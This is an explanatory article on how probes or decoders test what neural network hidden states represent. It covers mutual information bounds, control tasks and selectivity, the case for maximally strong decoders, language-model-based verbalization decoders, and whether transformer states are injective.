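# Usable information and description length as tests of what a neural network represents

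## What a decoder can show about a hidden state

A neural network processes an input in layers. For each input, every layer computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which the next layer takes as its input. To find out what information the hidden states hold, researchers often train a second, much smaller model to predict some property of the input from the states alone, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a film review is favourable. This second model is a decoder (most papers call it a probe). The network's weights stay frozen while the decoder trains, so the training does not change the hidden states.

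If the decoder succeeds, the property is recoverable from the states. Researchers often go further and conclude that the network represents the property. But a strong enough decoder can recover almost anything about the input, including facts that play no part in what the network does. Several proposals therefore tighten the test. One compares the decoder with a second decoder of the same design trained on random labels. Usable information counts only what a limited class of decoders can extract, and description length includes the bits needed to describe the decoder itself. Researchers disagree about whether any of these tests can distinguish representing a property from merely correlating with it.

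### A part-of-speech tagger

Part-of-speech tagging is a common test case. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, ran the language model LLaMA-3-8B over GUM, a collection of English texts from news, law, blogs and other genres. GUM has 252,284 tokens (words and punctuation marks), each with one of 17 tags such as noun, verb or determiner. For each token, they kept the hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers, at layer 30, near the end of the network. When the model split a word into pieces, they kept the state of the first piece. A decoder trained to predict the tags from these states reached an accuracy of 0.92.

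The simplest decoders are linear. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, give the general form:

ŷ = g(W h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, W is a matrix of learned weights, b is a list of learned offsets, and g is a function that turns the resulting scores into a prediction. If there are 17 tags and h has 4,096 numbers, W has one row per tag and 69,632 entries in total. More expressive decoders add nonlinear layers between h and the scores.

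The accuracy of 0.92 at layer 30 is compatible with the network having done little to work out parts of speech. Bondielli and colleagues also trained a decoder on layer 0, where the state is only the model's stored entry for the word piece and contains nothing from the rest of the sentence, and it reached 0.88. Some words do need their context. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of "love", which is a noun in "love is blind" but could be a verb elsewhere. Most words are less ambiguous, so a decoder can often identify the part of speech from the word alone. Bondielli and colleagues also caution that being able to recover information from a state does not imply that the network uses it.

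### Entropy, mutual information and what processing can do to them

Accuracy is a coarse measure, since it ignores how confident the decoder was and how hard the task was to begin with. Information theory offers a finer one. The entropy of a property Y is the average uncertainty about its value before one has seen anything:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum is over the possible values y, and the result is in bits. In a toy language where every word is a noun, an adjective, an adverb or a verb, each with probability 1/4, the entropy of a word's part-of-speech tag is 2 bits, because two well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to identify it.

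Now suppose that a network's hidden state has just two coordinates and codes a noun as (0,0), an adjective as (0,1), an adverb as (1,0) and a verb as (1,1). The conditional entropy H(Y|h) is the average uncertainty that remains once one has the state. Shannon mutual information is the difference:

I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y|h)

The two coordinates together leave no uncertainty about the part of speech, so the mutual information is 2 bits. If a later layer keeps only the first coordinate, a value of 0 leaves noun and adjective equally likely, and a value of 1 leaves adverb and verb equally likely. One bit of uncertainty remains, so the mutual information falls to 1 bit.

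Nothing that the network computes from the first coordinate alone can bring the lost bit back. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, a theorem that holds for any function c:

I(Y; h) ≥ I(Y; c(h))

A hidden state is computed from the input, and computation cannot create Shannon information, so the state can never hold more information about a property than the input did. Pimentel and colleagues argue that a sentence's states normally hold just as much as the sentence, because different sentences almost never produce identical states. Shannon information also doesn't depend on format. If the network recoded the four tags in some other one-to-one way, however convoluted, the mutual information would stay at 2 bits.

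For a real network nobody knows the true probabilities of the tags given the state, and this is where the decoder comes in. A decoder outputs its own probabilities q(y|h). Its average value of −log₂ q for the correct label, the cross-entropy H_q(Y|h), is in expectation never smaller than the true conditional entropy. Hence

I(Y; h) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y|h)

and any trained decoder supplies a lower bound, apart from sampling error. Pimentel and colleagues applied this to multilingual BERT, an earlier language model. They estimated the entropy of English tags at 3.61 bits (16 equally frequent tags would have given 4). Their decoder left 0.23 bits of uncertainty, so the states hold at least about 3.38 bits about the tag.

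### Correlation and representation

Mutual information measures statistical dependence, which is common. In a tree that is sensitive to moisture, rainier years produce more growth, as the University of Arizona's *The rings inside trees are beginning to tell a different story* (2024) explains. A decoder trained to estimate past rainfall from ring widths would recover a good number of bits. Yet there is a sense in which a street map represents a town and a tree trunk does not represent the weather. People use the map to find their way, and it can be wrong. If it shows a bridge that a flood swept away years ago, it misrepresents the town. A narrow ring in a wet year, perhaps because insects stripped the leaves, is an exception to the correlation between growth and rainfall, not a misrepresentation of the rain.

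Philosophers have made both points more carefully. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, smoke is the standard example of natural meaning. If smoke in the forest means fire, there was a fire. Natural meaning "does not generate falsity", whereas thoughts and sentences can be meaningful and false. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, applies this idea to language models. On her account, a network's states represent a property if they bear information about it, the network uses that information for its task, and the states can in principle misrepresent the property for a particular input. She shows why these conditions are needed with an invented case in which BERT wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher explains the error by saying BERT took "waltzes"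 for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if something inside BERT represents the word's part of speech, affects the verdict, and is wrong in this case.

Neuroscience has had the same difficulty for longer. According to the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Today, Ben Baker, Benjamin Lansdell and Konrad Kording found that neuroscientists use "representation" with up to three layers of meaning. Some neurons fire when a mouse sees a predator, which is a correlation. The firing may also cause the mouse to run, and its purpose may be to keep the mouse alive. A researcher who uses the word after showing only the correlation can easily sound as if they had shown all three.

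Machine learning papers use "representation" even more loosely. Harding notes that many apply it to any intermediate activation, and in that sense there is nothing to test. Others explicitly use the word to mean that information can be recovered from a state. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses linear decoders to test whether information such as the nesting depth of brackets is "explicitly represented", whether or not the model uses it. This is fine as a stipulation, but Barez and colleagues point out that a state can contain information "leftover" from earlier processing that no later computation uses, and a decoder would find that too.

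### A threshold and the three choices behind it

The proposals for tightening the test differ in what they measure, but they share a form:

state h represents property Y if R(Y; h) ≥ τ

R is some measure of recoverable information and τ is a threshold. R might be accuracy, accuracy minus the accuracy on random labels, or a number of bits. For description length the inequality reverses, since a shorter description is better. In Harding's explicit version, a decoder is successful if its average loss on held-out data is below some threshold, and a pattern of activations bears information about a property if and only if a successful decoder exists. She means this as a test for only the first of her three conditions, so using R alone to decide whether a network represents a property relies on it considerably more than she does.

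R depends on the decoder class V, the set of decoders allowed, as well as on h and Y, so we have to choose V before we can compute R. Suppose the property in the toy language is whether a word is a modifier, which is true of adjectives, coded (0,1), and adverbs, coded (1,0), and false of nouns and verbs. A linear decoder can only add up weighted coordinates. Any weight on the first coordinate that helps with adverbs hurts with verbs, and any weight on the second that helps with adjectives also hurts with verbs. The best a linear decoder can do, measured in bits, is to assign probability 1/2 every time, so it recovers nothing. A decoder that can check whether the two coordinates differ recovers the full bit from the same state. A low score therefore proves little, since, as Barez and colleagues observe, it may mean either that the information is absent or that the decoder is not expressive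 enough.

Harding leaves the value of τ open, and researchers choose their own. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) trains linear decoders to tell apart the two sides of matched pairs, where chance accuracy is 0.5, and says a property emerges at the first layer with an accuracy of 0.6. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) describes sentence patterns as "linearly encoded" after finding accuracies above 90%, where chance is 25%. As a share of the distance from chance to perfect accuracy, the first figure is 20% and the second about 87%.

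The exact threshold sometimes hardly matters. In the BERT study, all decoders are at or near chance on layer 1 and above 90% on layer 2, so almost any threshold in between places the start of the encoding at layer 2. The choice matters more for the part-of-speech tagger. LLaMA's layer 30 counts as representing parts of speech at a threshold of either 0.9 or 0.85, but layer 0, which holds only the stored entries for isolated word pieces, counts only at 0.85.

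The distribution of inputs is easier to overlook. A single hidden state has no mutual information with anything, because a quantity that never varies cannot reduce uncertainty. As Harding stresses, the whole pattern of states across many inputs carries the information, so someone has to specify the inputs. She takes the distribution from the task, so the distribution for sentiment analysis differs from the one for completing computer code. The choice of distribution can change the result even if everything else stays fixed. If the texts in the toy language contain only nouns and adjectives, the second coordinate alone marks the modifiers, and the linear decoder that recovered nothing now recovers the full bit.

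A version of the same problem occurs in real data. The tag entropies that Pimentel and colleagues estimated for eleven languages range from 2.73 bits for Telugu to 3.61 for English. Even a perfect decoder could not reach a threshold of 3 bits in Telugu, though BERT's states pass it in English. Dividing by the entropy fixes this case, but the entropy still depends on which texts the researcher used.

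### What would make the line principled

The three choices can always be fixed by stipulation, but to be more than a convention, the resulting criterion must at least classify the clear cases correctly. A decoder with a built-in English–French dictionary could recover the usual French translation from states that only identify each English word, though the network may never have processed any French. In the terms of Barez and colleagues, the translation is "computable from" the state without being "encoded in" it, and an acceptable criterion should not classify it as represented. Now suppose that a network closes brackets correctly, that its state carries a count of the open ones, and that altering the count changes where the network puts the closing bracket. A criterion that did not classify the count as represented would be hard to take seriously.

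The verdict also should not depend on the investigator's convenience. Linear decoders are popular partly because they train quickly and are easy to inspect, 0.6 is a round number, and researchers use the annotated texts that exist. If two laboratories disagree about what the same network represents only because one used a larger decoder, their disagreement is not about the network. A verdict that depends on the decoder class might still be acceptable if some fact about the network determined which class to use. Similarly, the boiling point of water depends on air pressure, but that does not make it arbitrary, because the pressure is a fact about the water's surroundings and not about the person measuring it.

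Finally, a criterion needs a reason for drawing the line where it does. Agreement on the clear cases isn't enough, because many different lines could sort those cases the same way and classify the rest differently. Causal theories of thought face a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if a mental state occurs in response to dogs and also to foxes in poor light, one needs a principled reason to say that it means dog and not dog-or-fox. With decoders, the problem arises from correlated properties. Word frequency, for example, correlates with part of speech, so a state that passes the threshold for one may also pass it for the other. Anyone who proposes a criterion must then explain why the state represents part of speech and not frequency, or accept that it represents both, along with every other property that correlates with them closely enough to pass.

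## Control tasks: has the decoder learned the task by itself?

If the hidden states make it easy to tell which word is which, a part-of-speech decoder can learn from its own training labels that "dog" is a noun and "although" a conjunction. The grammatical knowledge is then in the decoder's weights, not in the network's states. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a decoder can learn this way by giving it a task with random answers, for which no network could have organised its states.

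### How to build a control task

A control task keeps the hidden states and the set of possible labels from a real task and changes only which label goes with which word. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang used the Penn Treebank, a corpus of English text with 45 tags. They drew one tag at random for each word type (distinct word). Common tags were more likely to be drawn, so each tag is about as frequent as in the real task. Every occurrence of a word then got the same tag, in both the training and test text. If "dog" draws the adverb tag, for example, it is labeled an adverb in every sentence. They then trained a new decoder of the same design on these labels.

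The second task Hewitt and Liang adapted was dependency edge prediction. In a dependency tree, each word points to the word it grammatically depends on, so in "the dog barked", "the" points to "dog" and "dog" points to "barked". The decoder has to predict the position of the word being pointed to. For the control task, they assigned each word type one of three rules at random, with equal probability: every occurrence points to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A fixed random position for each type would not work, because sentences differ in length.

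Because each word's label is drawn independently, the label for "dog" gives no clue to the label for "cat", and neither grammar nor context helps. The decoder has to identify the word from the state and then output the label it stored for that word during training. For a word that never occurred in the training text, it can only guess. The highest expected accuracy on a control task is therefore the share of test tokens whose word occurred in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest.

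Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A selective decoder does well on the real task and badly on the random one.

### What the ELMo experiments found

Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two recurrent layers, and trained most of their decoders on the states of layer 1. The simplest decoder for tags was linear. For dependency edges it was bilinear, which means that it scores each pair of words through a single matrix of weights. They compared these with decoders that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The default settings gave these results, in percent and percentage points:

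| Decoder | Tags | Control | Selectivity | Edges | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear / bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The linear decoder and the decoder with one hidden layer differ by only 0.1 point on real tags, but by 21.6 points on random tags. A researcher who saw only the real scores would have no reason to prefer either decoder, and might credit the network with the extra 0.1 point when it could easily come from the decoder memorising. On dependency edges, the decoder with one hidden layer did better on the random rules than on the real grammar. Linear decoders can also memorise, since the one tested on tags learned 71.2% of the random ones.

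Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a decoder's inputs and units during training, was the most popular way to restrain decoders at the time. With 40% dropout, the selectivity of the tagging decoders with hidden layers fell slightly, from 4.5 to 4.1 and from 4.2 to 3.4. Dropout did help the simpler decoders, raising selectivity from 26.0 to 29.8 for the linear one and from 6.6 to 16.7 for the bilinear one.

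Making the hidden layers much smaller worked better. With 10 units instead of 1,000, the decoder with one hidden layer still tagged 97.2% of words correctly, but its control accuracy fell to 80.6%, so its selectivity rose to 16.6. Ten units are apparently enough to sort words into parts of speech, but having so few makes it harder to store a separate arbitrary label for each word. Training on fewer sentences also made the tagging decoders more selective, though it greatly reduced accuracy on dependency edges.

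Hewitt and Liang also found a difference in the decoders' mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the decoder with one hidden layer often tagged "Systems" as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. The linear decoder made this mistake much less often. They hypothesize that the larger decoder picks up signs of plurality and signs of being a name separately, and then combines them itself. If so, the combination should not count as something the network represents.

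### Layers and untrained networks

Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Several earlier studies had found that decoders tag parts of speech better from ELMo's layer 1 than from layer 2, and Hewitt and Liang's linear decoder did too, with 97.2% accuracy against 96.6%. But it was more selective on layer 2 (31.4) than on layer 1 (26.0). Layer 1 is closer to the stored entries for individual words, so a decoder can identify words from it more easily, which may explain its lead of 0.6 points in accuracy. Hewitt and Liang conclude only that accuracy does not show which layer represents parts of speech better, not that layer 2 does. On dependency edges, the bilinear decoder was about equally selective on both layers (6.7 and 6.2).

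An older safeguard is the untrained baseline, in which the researcher runs the same test on a network with random weights. If the decoder succeeds there too, its success does not depend on what the network learned. Hewitt and Liang's version kept ELMo's trained word entries and passed them through recurrent layers with random weights. The decoder with one hidden layer tagged 97.1% of words correctly from these states and 97.0% from the trained layer 2, so accuracy showed no benefit from training the recurrent layers. Selectivity, however, was 1.6 for the random layers and 8.8 for layer 2, which suggests that the decoder relied much more on identifying words when the layers were random.

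Untrained baselines are still needed for tasks where giving each word a random label makes no sense. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, studied seven language models on six languages, including Swahili, Hausa and Igbo. They built a control task for part-of-speech tags, and selectivity was positive at every layer in every language except Igbo, whose language family is scarce in the models' training data. The topic of a news article belongs to the whole text, and the name of a person or place can span several words, so for those tasks they compared the trained networks with random ones. In Luganda, decoders did worse at news topics on some trained layers than on the random network, and Aduah and Meyer could not explain why.

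### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel and colleagues agree that decoders need baselines but reject control tasks as the baseline. They first object that a control task removes ambiguity, because even an ambiguous word such as "love" always gets the same label. Since the labels are also random, the task may be fairly trivial and unlike natural language.

A defender of control tasks can reply that they do not need to look like language, because they are meant to measure one shortcut (identify the word, recall its label). A more realistic task would let the decoder succeed in other ways and so measure the shortcut less cleanly. We think this reply is right, but the objection still limits what we can learn from selectivity. When a word's tag depends on the sentence, recalling a label for the word is not enough. A control task does not show how the decoder handled these cases, which are also the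 ones where the network's processing of context matters most.

Pimentel and colleagues also point out that a lookup table with no learned parameters solves the control task optimally. It returns the training label for any word that occurred in training and the most common label for any other word. Its accuracy is 1 − u·e, where u is the share of test tokens whose words did not occur in training and e is the error rate of guessing the most common label for those tokens. If u is 5% and e is 87%, the accuracy is about 95.7%.

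This matters less than it may seem, because the lookup table reads words and the decoder reads hidden states. The decoder has to recover the word from the state, and then needs enough capacity to store all the labels. One of Hewitt and Liang's larger decoders reached 94.1% on random tags, so the linear decoder's 71.2% reflects its own limits, not the task's. A pure memoriser should also do best on a test of memorising. However, the formula implies that a corpus with many unseen words lowers the highest possible control accuracy, which can raise selectivity without any difference in the network.

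Pimentel and colleagues raise a deeper objection. Anyone who speaks a language has memorised thousands of words, so they question why a good decoder should be bad at memorising. The best reply is that selectivity is meant to penalise memorising by the decoder, not by the network. If the network has learned that "walk" is usually a verb, and its state for "walk" resembles its states for other verbs, a decoder can identify it as a verb without storing anything about "walk". But if the network stores each word's part of speech with no pattern shared between words, a selective decoder would probably miss this, because it could only recover the tags by learning the words one at a time. Selectivity therefore favours properties that the network codes systematically. This preference may be justified, since later layers might find systematic codes easier to use, but the control task itself does not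 justify it.

The two sides also interpret the same results differently. Pimentel and colleagues take the mistakes with names ending in "-s" as a reason to use the best decoder available, because the more accurate decoder will mislead us less often overall. But both decoders read the same states, so if one makes a mistake that the other avoids, the states alone cannot explain it, and we cannot tell from a gain of 0.1 point in overall accuracy which mistakes are due to the network. For ELMo's layer 2, they argue that the linear decoder shows only that the information is more accessible there than in the random layers. This interpretation is fair and fits what Hewitt and Liang measured. It leaves open whether we should care about accessibility, which Pimentel and colleagues agree needs a rigorous definition.

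### A control score depends on the network too

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case in which control tasks and untrained baselines give opposite verdicts. Instead of attaching a separate decoder to the language model GPT-2, they put a trainable prefix of 200 vectors before the text and read the part of speech from the model's own prediction of the next symbol. GPT-2's weights stayed frozen. They compared the prefix with two ordinary decoders, and repeated everything on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. The accuracies were:

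| Decoder | Tags, trained | Control, trained | Tags, random | Control, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Hidden-layer decoder | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

On the trained network, the prefix has a selectivity of 19.80, the lowest of the three, against 40.81 for the linear decoder. But the prefix seems to learn the least by itself, because on the random network its accuracy on real tags is 13.14%, barely better than the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag. Li, Cotterell and Sachan conclude that accuracy on a control task depends on both the network's states and how expressive the decoder is. If it depended only on the decoder, the control scores should not have fallen when they randomised the network.

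This corrects Hewitt and Liang's claim that only the decoder itself can learn a control task. The states don't contain the random labels, but they do contain the word's identity, and some states make it easier to find than others. The correction doesn't invalidate their method. They already assume that the states affect the control score when they explain the difference between ELMo's two layers, and they attribute accuracy to the states and the decoder together.

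We are also less sure than Li, Cotterell and Sachan that the prefix learns little by itself. GPT-2 does most of the decoding when one trains a prefix, so randomising its weights damages both the decoder and the states. If the score is then low, we can't tell whether the earlier high score came from the decoder or the states. They mention a related possibility, that the prefix may work by adjusting the computation inside the network's layers, which noise would disrupt. In this case neither baseline isolates what the decoder contributes.

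The choice of which weights to randomise also matters. Linear decoders learned random tags more easily from ELMo's untrained baseline than from its trained layer 1 (75.7% against 71.2%), but less easily from random GPT-2 than from trained GPT-2. One likely reason is that the ELMo baseline kept its trained word entries, while the GPT-2 baseline kept no trained weights.

### Fitting the control to the suspected shortcut

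Word identity is the obvious shortcut for part-of-speech tags, but other properties have other shortcuts. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) faced one unrelated to words in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They studied the language models LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks. When a model writes out its reasoning step by step, it produces a hidden state for each token. They copied each of these states into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the state "recovering" if the answer was then correct and "failed" otherwise, and used a linear decoder to predict the label from the state.

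The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that the decoder scores a random recovering state above a random failed one. Guessing gives 0.5. On questions they had not trained on, the decoders averaged 0.836 for LLaMA and 0.796 for Qwen. But states from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a decoder could do well by estimating how far along a state is and predicting the usual success rate for that position.

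Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls for this. Their origin control carries over Hewitt and Liang's design, with positions in place of words: all states at the same position get one random label, and the overall share of recovering states stays about the same. In their within-position control, they kept the real labels but shuffled them among the states at each position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the labels no longer match the questions they came from. The average results were:

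| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Selectivity | Within-position control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The within-position control is more useful because it measures how well a decoder can do using the shortcut, whereas the origin control measures how well it can memorise an arbitrary label for each position. Knowing each position's success rate helped little, giving scores of 0.552 and 0.532. Selectivity against the within-position control was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, though barely so for Qwen on Causal Judgement, a set of questions about causation. The decoder was close to guessing on that task, with an AUROC of 0.524, and its selectivity was 0.042 against the within-position control and −0.021 against the origin control.

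The same control shows that position explains very little of how well decoders transfer between tasks. A decoder trained on one task and tested on another averaged 0.663 for LLaMA and 0.630 for Qwen, while the within-position controls reached only 0.518 and 0.507.

We find this control more convincing than a generic one would have been, but it accounts only for position. Some questions are probably easier than others, and more of their states may recover the answer. A decoder that could tell easy questions from hard ones would beat the within-position control, because the shuffle breaks the link between a state's label and its question. Ruling this out would require another control, such as one that compares states only within the same question, though a good score on any control still leaves open shortcuts that nobody has thought to test.

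### Decoders that are themselves language models

Some recent decoders describe hidden states in words. Patchscopes, as Barez and colleagues explain, inserts a state from the network under study into a language model while the model processes a prompt. The prompt might be a series of repetitions such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135" that ends in a placeholder. The inserted state replaces the model's own state at the placeholder, and the model's continuation serves as a description of the inserted state. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) also fine-tunes the language model to answer questions about the states it receives.

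Such a decoder has learned a great deal about the world before it sees any hidden states. It is a much more powerful version of the decoder with a built-in English–French dictionary. Random labels are a poor test of this prior knowledge because they measure what a decoder can memorise while training on the states, not what it had already learned.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, designed more suitable tests. They first took six kinds of factual question from earlier evaluations of these decoders, such as which currency a country uses. As a baseline, they gave the language model the original text and the question, but no hidden states. When Llama 3.1 8B was both the decoder and the network being decoded, LIT and the baseline each answered 64% correctly on average, and Patchscopes 38%. With Ministral 8B, the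 baseline averaged 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. LIT did beat the baseline on some questions, notably which sport an athlete plays (84% against 76% with Llama). In general, though, a decoder can answer these questions without any information about the network beyond the text it was given.

They then checked whether the decoder could have obtained the text from the states. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from Llama's states at layer 15, then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary Llama model, which matched or beat LIT on four of the six kinds of question. This shows that reconstructing the text would be enough for most of LIT's performance, though it does not prove that LIT does so internally.

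In the more direct test, Li and colleagues trained the network under study, but not the decoder, on biographies of invented people, with facts such as each person's country and favourite food. In one version, these facts fitted the stereotypes that go with the person's name, and LIT seemed to decode well, naming the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people and trained the network again, the figure fell to 3%. In a third version, both the people and the facts were pure fantasy, and Patchscopes and LIT scored zero on every question, even though the network had learned the answers.

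In the reverse test, they trained the decoder on the fantasy facts and gave it states from a network that had never learned them. A faithful decoder should have failed, but LIT scored between 12% and 45% depending on the question, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%. Some of this could be lucky guessing, because each question had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes counts as correct if any of several outputs contains the right one. But even the guesses must draw on the decoder's training, since the network had never learned these facts.

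They also tested a decoder and a network that had both learned the fantasy facts. LIT then averaged 24% over the six questions, against 27% when only the decoder had learned the facts. For Patchscopes, the averages were 35% and 37%. If we treat the network without the facts as the control, selectivity would be slightly negative for both methods. The comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the network's own knowledge contributed anything.

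These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and mostly factual questions, so they do not show that every decoder of this kind fails. But Barez and colleagues consider the problem severe and common in existing decoders, and cite a further 2026 study by Jakkli and colleagues in support. They also describe newer decoders that train on more varied data. This training may stop a decoder from memorising superficial links between states and descriptions, but it does not remove what the decoder already knows. The newer decoders would still have to pass a test in which the decoder and the network have learned different things.

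### Why there is no passing score

Selectivity helps a researcher choose between decoders. If two decoders are equally accurate on the same states, the one that is much worse at predicting random labels provides better evidence about the states. Hewitt and Liang recommend selectivity for this purpose but do not propose a value above which a state represents a property.

It is hard to say how high selectivity must be for a layer to count as representing a property. With a threshold of 20 points, ELMo's layer 1 would represent parts of speech when tested with the linear decoder (26.0), but not with the decoder with one hidden layer, even after Hewitt and Liang had cut it down to 10 units (16.6). The random recurrent layers would also pass with the linear decoder, at 20.6. Even the more natural-looking threshold of zero gives conflicting results for layer 1, where one decoder found 92.3% of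 the dependency edges but had a selectivity of −0.7. It would be strange to conclude from this that the layer does not represent grammatical structure, when the bilinear decoder has a selectivity of 6.6 on the same states.

Even the choice of decoder is not always clear. On tags, the linear decoder gains selectivity and loses almost no accuracy. On dependency edges, the bilinear decoder is the most selective of the three with default settings, but it finds 89.0% of the edges, compared with 93.9% for the decoder with two hidden layers. Hewitt and Liang accept that a researcher might reasonably prefer a decoder with hidden layers there, because a bilinear one seems unable to extract some of the information about syntax. A control task cannot determine how much accuracy to give up for a point of selectivity, because that depends on whether one is more worried about missing information that the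 states contain or about crediting them with something the decoder learned.

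## The argument for the strongest possible decoder

Pimentel and colleagues recommend that researchers use the best decoder available, however complex it is, whereas Hewitt and Liang prefer decoders that learn little by themselves.

They argue that researchers train decoders to learn how much information a hidden state carries about a property, and that Shannon mutual information is the natural measure of this. Any decoder gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better decoder gives a tighter bound, so the best decoder gives the best estimate.

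### Why a better decoder gives a tighter bound

Let p(y|h) be the true probability of a label given the state, and q(y|h) the decoder's. E stands for the average over states and labels as they actually occur. Then

H_q(Y|h) = −E[log₂ q(y|h)]
= −E[log₂ p(y|h)] + E[log₂ (p(y|h) / q(y|h))]
= H(Y|h) + KL(p‖q)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of bits that the decoder loses because its probabilities differ from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if they match. Since I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y|h), it follows that

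I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H_q(Y|h) + KL(p‖q)

In the toy language, a state with only the first coordinate holds 1 bit of information about the tag and leaves two tags equally likely. Suppose a decoder always gives one of the two remaining tags a probability of 3/4 and the other 1/4. Its cross-entropy is 1.21 bits, so its estimate of the mutual information is 2 − 1.21 = 0.79 bits. The missing 0.21 bits are the KL term. A better decoder would recover them, but no decoder's estimate could exceed 1 bit on average.

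The decoder's size does not appear in the equation, but a very large decoder can overfit its training labels and assign low probabilities to the correct labels on new text. Pimentel and colleagues therefore trained 50 decoders of varying depth and width for each estimate and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data.

On this view, Hewitt and Liang pose a false dichotomy when they ask whether the states encode grammar or the decoder has learned the task, because learning the task just means bringing q closer to p. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, reply that the dichotomy is real, because the same equation allows a low cross-entropy to come from high mutual information or from a low KL term. They are right about comparisons, because if one layer gets a lower cross-entropy than another, its decoder may simply have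 fitted better. But a low KL term cannot produce a low cross-entropy by itself, since even a perfect decoder has a cross-entropy of H(Y) − I(Y; h). If the states held little information about the tags, no decoder could predict new tags well from them. Hewitt and Liang's worry still applies in one respect, which is that we may not learn much about the network from finding this information in its states.

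### The states hold as much as the sentence

Pimentel and colleagues' second result shows how serious that worry is. Suppose no two sentences produce the same states. Then some function takes the states back to the sentence. Write s for the sentence, f for the network and f⁻¹ for the inverse, and apply the data-processing inequality twice:

I(Y; s) ≥ I(Y; f(s))
I(Y; f(s)) ≥ I(Y; f⁻¹(f(s))) = I(Y; s)

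The information in the states is at most the information in the sentence and also at least that much, so the two are equal.

The proof does not depend on what Y is or on what the network has learned. It applies equally to parts of speech and to the usual French translation of each word, and it holds at every layer where sentences still have distinct states, even in a network with random weights. A threshold on Shannon mutual information therefore cannot be used to distinguish a trained network from an untrained one, and it classifies the French translation as represented whenever the English sentence determines it.

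### Do different sentences get different states?

Pimentel and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors of real numbers, so two sentences would have the same state with probability zero if the network assigned states at random. But networks don't assign states at random. A network that multiplied everything by zero would give every sentence the same state, even though it had just as many vectors available.

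In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts produce different final states, with probability one, in transformers that process text from left to right, as most current language models do. They treat the distance between the two final states as a function of the network's weights. This function is real-analytic (smooth in a strong sense), so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so thin that randomly drawn weights land in it with probability zero. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the two prompts. They then show that any finite number of ordinary gradient descent steps keeps the weights out of the thin set with probability one. The proof does not cover BERT, which processes text in both directions. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder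 and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for transformers, but only before training.

Pimentel and colleagues assume that the state of every token is unique, but models that read from left to right violate this assumption. In such a model, "dog" has the same state in "the dog barked" and "the dog slept", because the model has not yet read the last word. The theorem still holds because it only requires different sentences to have different sequences of states.

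A more serious problem is that all these arguments treat states as exact real numbers, while computers store numbers with finite precision. At 16 bits per number, a state of 4,096 numbers can take at most 2^65,536 values. A vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows more than 2^67,000 prompts of 4,000 tokens, so some of those prompts must share a final state.

Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but near-collisions also occur in simpler texts. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) gave the language model Gemma 7B a string of 1s and then the same string with one more 1. At around 50 digits, the difference between the two final states was close to the smallest that the number format can represent. The states converged more slowly when the digits varied.

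Collisions seem much rarer in ordinary text. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final states of 100,000 prompts from sources such as Wikipedia and computer code, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, also found none in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits, but found a modest number after rounding to 4 bits. A few collisions would barely affect the theorem's conclusion. If one token in a thousand shared its state with a token in another sentence, the states would lose at most 0.004 bits of information about a tag with 16 possible values (0.001 × log₂ 16).

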